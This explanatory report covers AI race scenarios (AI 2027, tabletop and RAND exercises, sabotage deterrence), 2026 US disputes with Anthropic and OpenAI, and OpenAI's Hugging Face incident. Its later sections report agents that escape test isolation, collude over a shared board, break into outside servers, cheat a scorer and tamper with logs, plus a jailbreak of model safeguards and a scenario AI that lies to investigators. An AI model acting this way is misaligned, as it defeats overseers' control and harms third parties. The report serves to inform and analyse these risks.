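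In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about their work. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down because of their lies. Its replacement, Safer-1, also has bad goals, but it reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

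By December OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown. In response, the president uses emergency powers over industry to give it most of the computing power of the next five American developers. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's.

Then OpenBrain speeds up again. In April 2028 some of its researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, a superintelligence whose safety case came mostly from other AIs. The company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. So even the hopeful ending includes a hasty decision made for fear of China, and the decision turns out well because the writers made Safer-4 aligned.

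### What forces the choice

Only two committee members vote differently in the two endings, and reasonable people could disagree given this evidence. Suppose the committee thinks that slowing down has a 50% chance of handing the lead to China, and that this would be half as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose also that Agent-4 would certainly take over if it were misaligned and OpenBrain kept using it. Slowing down is then better if Agent-4 has more than a 25% chance of being misaligned. One member might put that chance at 15% and another at 40%.

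A longer lead would make the decision much easier. If OpenBrain were a year ahead, a three-month investigation might carry only a 5% risk of losing the lead, and slowing down would be worthwhile if the chance of misalignment were above 2.5%.

The committee also has to decide before it can get good evidence. The contradictory lies come to light only after OpenBrain has cut off the shared memory and brought in outsiders, so if the committee had demanded proof of misalignment before slowing down, it would never have got any. OpenBrain made this worse by keeping the project secret, which meant only about ten human alignment researchers had been working on it.

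The lack of an agreement with China also matters, although China wants one in the story. Its diplomats first raise arms control in August, but the Americans show little interest. A longer lead makes a pause easier, but it doesn't make the leading company want to pause. In October, OpenBrain's leaders say they can't stop because DeepCent is close. In November, when DeepCent has fallen further behind, they say they shouldn't stop because they are winning.

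*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario made with Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, changes the original story by putting two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, which was closer to the state of the industry in 2026. With rivals that close, a committee at one company would control much less of the race. The later scenario also questions whether OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down so easily. One of the original writers had considered this objection and kept the story as it was, partly because Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics.

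### Intelligence Rising

In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about an AI race, different people play the rivals, whereas in a written scenario one group of writers decides what both sides do. Players usually form four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter hadn't worked. The game also has an online version, but its designers say they learn more from games played in person.

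*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. It found that races tended to be destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these weren't always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

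Forty-three games is a respectable number, and the agreements are evidence that rivals in a race can sometimes cooperate. Facilitators' impressions can show that an outcome is possible, but they aren't a reliable measure of how often players deploy unsafe systems. Reaching an agreement is also easier with someone across the table than with a foreign government that may be hiding a data centre. But governments may have years to build trust, while players have only an afternoon.

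### Exercises at RAND

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has run many more sessions, but they test something different. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios over about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours, so they averaged about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of sessions so far in the hundreds.

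The players form a mock version of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players work out what the crisis means and how to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another crisis. The largest of the three published series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), involved 119 people in ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic.

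The players advise only the American government, so China's moves come from the script. The exercises can show whether officials have a workable plan and where they disagree, but not whether two governments would push each other into deploying AI hastily. They also begin after a crisis has started. In the Viral Uplift exercises, for example, officials respond to a virus that is already spreading, when it is too late to withhold the AI that designed it.

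### Deterrence by sabotage

OpenBrain's committee regarded sabotaging the Chinese project as extreme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will sabotage rival AI projects, and says the threat could prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy," by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A state that sees a rival's project nearing success will therefore disable it. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to build superintelligence first. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

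Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state under MAIM can therefore wait and break the rival's system if necessary, which the players in Tan's model of pre-emption can't do.

Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or with corrupting a model, and go as far as destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of this kind may arise by default. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of the German bomb programme in the Second World War, and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage a weapon they fear, but are weak evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, since Iran continued to enrich uranium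 after the attacks and North Korea built its bomb.

### Hurrying and hiding

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. A leader that fears sabotage therefore has a reason to hide its work and protect its data centres. It also has a reason to hurry, because rivals can't sabotage a project that finishes before they notice it.

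In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2, and the US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has already put 40% of its AI computing power in a protected zone and disconnected it from outside networks. DeepCent rushes to put the stolen model to work. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's growing lead later allows American cyberattacks to slow China's progress by 40%, so that six months' work takes ten months, but the Chinese project continues.

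Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make covert sabotage harder by improving surveillance. If the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which they call a "dangerously unstable situation". A state might then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it build superintelligence.

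Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already secretly compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its own strength. Its enemy might do the same, and both could go to war expecting to win.

Hendrycks and his co-authors respond to the worry about escalation partly by comparing MAIM with the alternative. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, because China would act to stop it. They also want states to agree on what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

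These measures would make sabotage less deadly and secret projects harder to hide. They would do less to prevent haste, because a leader that expects to finish within weeks may still gamble that its rivals will react too slowly. The threat of sabotage works best against a project that needs a long time and a lot of visible equipment, but recursive self-improvement could make the final stage very short. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in about four months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do accept that MAIM has one advantage over a race, since it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up.

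### Conclusions built into the game

A common criticism of these exercises is that the designers decide the result when they write the rules. Readers of *AI 2027* know that Agent-4 is plotting because the writers say so. If the writers had made the warnings a false alarm, the 6–4 vote to continue would have looked sensible. The race ending is therefore not evidence that systems like Agent-4 will be misaligned. The 25 tabletop exercises don't fully solve this problem, because players could respond only to the assumptions they were given.

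Games about races have the same weakness, because their rules can decide the outcome. If the rules guarantee that transformative AI arrives within a few turns, players can never discover that it was much further away. If safety measures always slow players down, careful players always fall behind. The outcome also depends on who plays. After one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, a participant thought that the China team had been too timid and should have pushed harder for an early deal.

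Designers could test how much their assumptions matter by running the same war game many times and changing one assumption, such as the length of the lead or whether the AI is misaligned. If players rushed even with a long lead and a well-tested treaty, that would be strong evidence that rivalry alone can cause haste. If they rushed only when the lead was short, governments would have more reason to protect the leader's lead.

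Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They wrote the race ending first, as the outcome they found most plausible, and then looked for a way people might stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either path as a plan, though they think slowing down was the better choice.

They have changed their forecasts more than once. In July 2025 they made their median date for an AI that could match the best human programmers a year and a half later. That November they added a note saying that when they published, they had considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates had been somewhat later. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 moved the forecasts earlier. All of its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

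Their advice has become clearer too. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for this. The delay in the slowdown ending is only a few months. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would have the United States resume only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

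## The US government's disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI over use and release in 2026

In *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to let a company keep using its most capable model. American officials made smaller decisions of this kind in 2026. In February, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on how the military could use its AI, but by June other parts of the government were holding back new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

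### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't at first regard these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from facts that neither side disputed.

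In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the administration calls him the secretary of war), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved, might one day be vital to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. That objection could lapse as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had fallen behind AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into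 a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent mass surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

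At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

### OpenAI's agreement on the same day

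That night Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), dated 28 February, confirms that the two sides had agreed the day before, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI didn't say when the talks began. It said it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and that it had been working hard on them, so the preparation was probably less hasty than the signing.

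Altman soon wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out that Friday and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described internal messages in which Altman told employees he was trying to "save" Anthropic. Many of OpenAI's employees were unconvinced and signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

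By 2 March the two sides had agreed on extra wording. The table compares it with the terms OpenAI had published two days earlier.

| Subject | Terms of 27 February | Terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | No specific term | The ban on surveillance includes it |
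| The National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | No specific term | They need a separate agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The changes brought OpenAI close to Anthropic's position on surveillance but not on weapons, where the contract forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids. OpenAI said these limits would hold even if the rules changed, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. The models would also run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That argument assumes a weapon couldn't take instructions from a distant model over a network.

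The arrangement gave OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had had. After Anthropic handed its models to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see how anyone used them, change them or switch them off. Its two limits were contract terms with no technical enforcement. OpenAI runs its own filters and can update them. The Pentagon seems to have objected mainly to a supplier reserving the right to refuse lawful uses. If it had mainly feared that a supplier might interfere with an operation, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more.

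Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Nolan that the other developers had let the administration "play them off against one another as market competitors". OpenAI said it shared both of Anthropic's limits, so the two companies might have done better by holding out together. But each had reason to expect that the Pentagon would find another supplier. By early May eight companies, not including Anthropic, had agreed to supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

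The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's extra wording within three days, which suggests that a slightly slower negotiation could have secured it from the start. But the Pentagon may have agreed only because of the public reaction to the first version.

### Is a contractual limit a veto?

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

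At a hearing in Washington on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses of its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She added that the software might contain limits the military didn't know about. The worry about a veto is reasonable in principle, because a commander can't stop mid-battle to ask a supplier for permission, and voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president.

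There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted such a role. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the limits when necessary, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions. A phone call during an operation would still give the company a veto over that use, but any supplier that declines to sell its product for some purpose has a similar power, and the customer can usually buy from another supplier.

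On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked a back door into deployed models. The government's only remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email about the contract in which Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here." He sent it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

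On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law, upholding it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, partly because it didn't want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

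The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Under them, a developer is free to criticise the government but risks losing military work, including work through contractors, if it insists on its own limits.

### The withholding of Claude Mythos

Anthropic was meanwhile voluntarily holding back a model. On 7 April it revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says this disclosure jolted the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

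Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that could use it to repair important software. The first group included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finding flaws had become faster than checking and repairing them, so the partners needed time as well as access to the model.

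Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Axios had reported in early May, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos.

The White House wanted Mythos for its own agencies. Officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss wider government access, seven weeks after Trump had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, and were soon drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation. But at the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, it cited security and a shortage of computing power, perhaps because it feared that more customers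 would leave less computing power for the government. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint. After several weeks of talks with officials and others, it announced on 2 June that it was giving access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it couldn't yet offer such abilities to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 was the same model as the new Mythos 5, which went to selected partners, but with much stricter safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, and outside testers had been attacking the safeguards for weeks. The safeguards must therefore have been well advanced on 2 June, which makes that day's statement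 hard to explain. OpenAI's progress gave Anthropic an obvious reason to hurry, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic received an order on 12 June, under export-control law, to deny all foreign nationals access to both new models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

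The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't properly compare the two sides' arguments.

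Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. An Axios source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI complied and began with 20 partners. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that this was "not our preferred long term model".

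Neither restriction lasted long. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the request became public. Mythos stayed restricted, and in September Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, only to vetted organisations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

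During the wait, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The filter is an improvement, but a small one if the technique was as harmless as Anthropic thought. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman did not describe any of the changes OpenAI made in its talks with officials, so outsiders can't tell what the public gained from OpenAI's delay.

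Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. The company warned that recalling every model with a narrow flaw of this kind would halt nearly all releases, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass. It later promised officials early access to its most capable models for testing. Altman also welcomed government testing, provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

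### A split among supporters of fast AI

The administration had taken office hostile to such rules. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled that David Sacks had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to win regulation. After Mythos, officials spent weeks drafting an order that would let developers volunteer their strongest models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new drugs, but other officials, including Sacks, quickly played down the comparison.

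Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. A few hours before, Sacks, who had supported the work, called to say it was a mistake, according to The Daily Beast. Musk and Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, while Anthropic and OpenAI favoured it. Trump postponed it, telling reporters that he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 2 June he signed an order that kept testing voluntary and put the NSA in charge of assessing the risks. Ten days later the government used binding export controls to stop Fable 5.

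Sacks had by then stepped back from daily work at the White House, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had gained influence. In late June Sacks complained publicly, writing that Trump had been right a year earlier to try to win the AI race by favouring innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported similar reactions from business. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that rapid progress had come from developers constantly overtaking one another. The investor Paul Kedrosky expected the value of AI companies to fall if the government could delay their best products.

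The officials who wanted restrictions did not oppose fast AI development. Both camps wanted to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about whether releasing a model like Mythos would help. Sacks saw it mainly as a product that would strengthen American companies, while officials concerned with security saw it as a tool that foreign spies and criminals could use against American networks.

Which camp is right depends a good deal on how scarce advanced cybersecurity ability is among AI models. Axios reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If that is correct, holding back American models keeps little from China's government and leaves American companies without tools that attackers may already have. China's progress would also make repairing software more urgent. Early access for defenders, which Anthropic had arranged on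 its own in April, meets that need better than a delay for everybody.

Some people in the industry cared more about knowing the rules than about how strict they were. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". One weakness of written rules is that developers might tune their models to pass whatever tests the government chose, as Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned.

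### Why the pressure worked differently on each company

The Pentagon's demand didn't make Anthropic give way, and it probably affected OpenAI more. The Pentagon punished Anthropic while offering work to other developers, so a company that held out alone would be worse off. A large private customer could have applied some of this pressure, but it couldn't have threatened to cut a supplier off from every federal agency and military contractor. Still, OpenAI had been preparing for classified work and might have signed a similar contract later in the spring, so the dispute seems to have affected the contract's date and first draft more than OpenAI's decision to sign.

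The June restrictions affected both leading developers within about two weeks, so neither lost much ground to the other. This partly removes the fear of waiting alone, which drives developers to release in the stag hunt. The officials don't seem to have planned this, since they began with one company and a single reported flaw. They also had no way to delay Chinese developers.

The delays were also short. Fable 5 was off the market for less than three weeks, while one of GPT-4's testers had said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. And a review before release does little about what a model does inside the company. On 21 July, twelve days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

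A government that buys these models has its own interest in who else gets them. In April the White House sought more access to Mythos for its agencies while opposing more access for companies. It may have been right about the security risk, but it would have been more credible as a regulator if it weren't also a customer.

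## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the release of GPT-6 Astra

A review of new releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for it. The break-in happened during internal tests, in the same week that GPT-5.6 became generally available. Within two months, OpenAI had disclosed the incident, paused some of its training and released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

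### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were stuck then found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for answers. They got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and, on 11 July, into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling, also copied some private test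 data to a public page. In the following week, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly.

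All this work gained the agents nothing. They had read online that the test accepted an answer only if it came from exploiting the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version didn't check how an answer was obtained, and most of the agents already had one that would have passed.

OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on a task. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical, while one that had hesitated went ahead after another agent told it to. Because the agents shared a message board, a few that were willing to break the rules could enable hundreds more to do the same.

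The investigation lasted only six days, but METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. The findings are therefore easier to rely on than those of METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It published an account on 16 July blaming an autonomous system of AI agents, and had already brought in the FBI when the two companies first spoke around 20 July, according to The Decoder. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

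OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, and the tests continued despite an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the managers who handled the problem didn't know what the other team had seen in May.

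The tests also lacked safeguards that OpenAI gave its customers. In a later experiment, running a model with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software made it over 100 times less likely to attack the systems it was running on. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but hadn't applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them using what it had learned from the incident. But even an alert several days later would have come before 19 July.

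### The warnings OpenAI set aside

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly securing its newest models or monitoring them during tests of their abilities. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warning.

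An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and had slowed some development while it strengthened its research and testing. His answer, reported in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a summary of the newspaper's story, doesn't explain the reply that the two employees received. Employees also said that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved.

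This is unusually direct evidence that a release date took priority over a safety concern, because the newspaper saw the employees' messages and the concern was about what later failed. It is weaker evidence that the deadline caused the break-in. The employees may not have had ExploitGym in mind, and the model that did most of the damage had no release date. The deadline would better explain a general habit of testing quickly with little monitoring than this one test.

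Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI now estimates that it adds about 20% to what the monitored work uses. A developer short of both computing power and time would have had two reasons to put off monitoring.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models, too, escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* author, said that OpenAI's safeguards and training were poor but that other companies were not much better. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) demanded that the executives who ignored the emails be replaced. If Kokotajlo is right, replacing them would remove only part of the problem.

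Warnings also depend on employees who are willing to give them. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three people fired by OpenAI said in October that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right about all three, other employees may become more reluctant to object.

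### What stopped, and until when

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had slowed its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three stops of quite different lengths. Two involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Work that stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
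|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which advanced models could run code or use the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly, while many of Astra's were still waiting on 18 August | Each job had to meet stricter rules on isolation |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and extend monitoring |
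| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs had to test the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment |

OpenAI also required monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from the monitors is false, they should pause the work.

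The break-in was only one reason for the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, which played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws and devise attacks on many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level, and the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This earlier commitment therefore seems to have had some effect. Anthropic had made a comparable promise about training but withdrew it in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

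OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming and decided for itself when it had met them. It gave no figure for how much "more evidence of alignment" the largest run required. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means taking however long is needed to meet a reasonable standard. On that view, two weeks could be the right length, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the standard. It didn't help that several senior people had recently left, including the heads of safety systems and ethics, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted.

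### The evidence that Astra was better aligned

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first suspecting it was dangerous enough to require a pause. By then OpenAI had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. A few organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing code to exploit a flaw.

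OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. The table gives some of the results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Lower is better in each row.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the permitted target in a hard or impossible hacking task | 48% | 0% |
| Misbehaved while operating a computer | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, with a second AI system reviewing its actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
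| Made things up, in OpenAI's own test | 12.2% | 4.2% |

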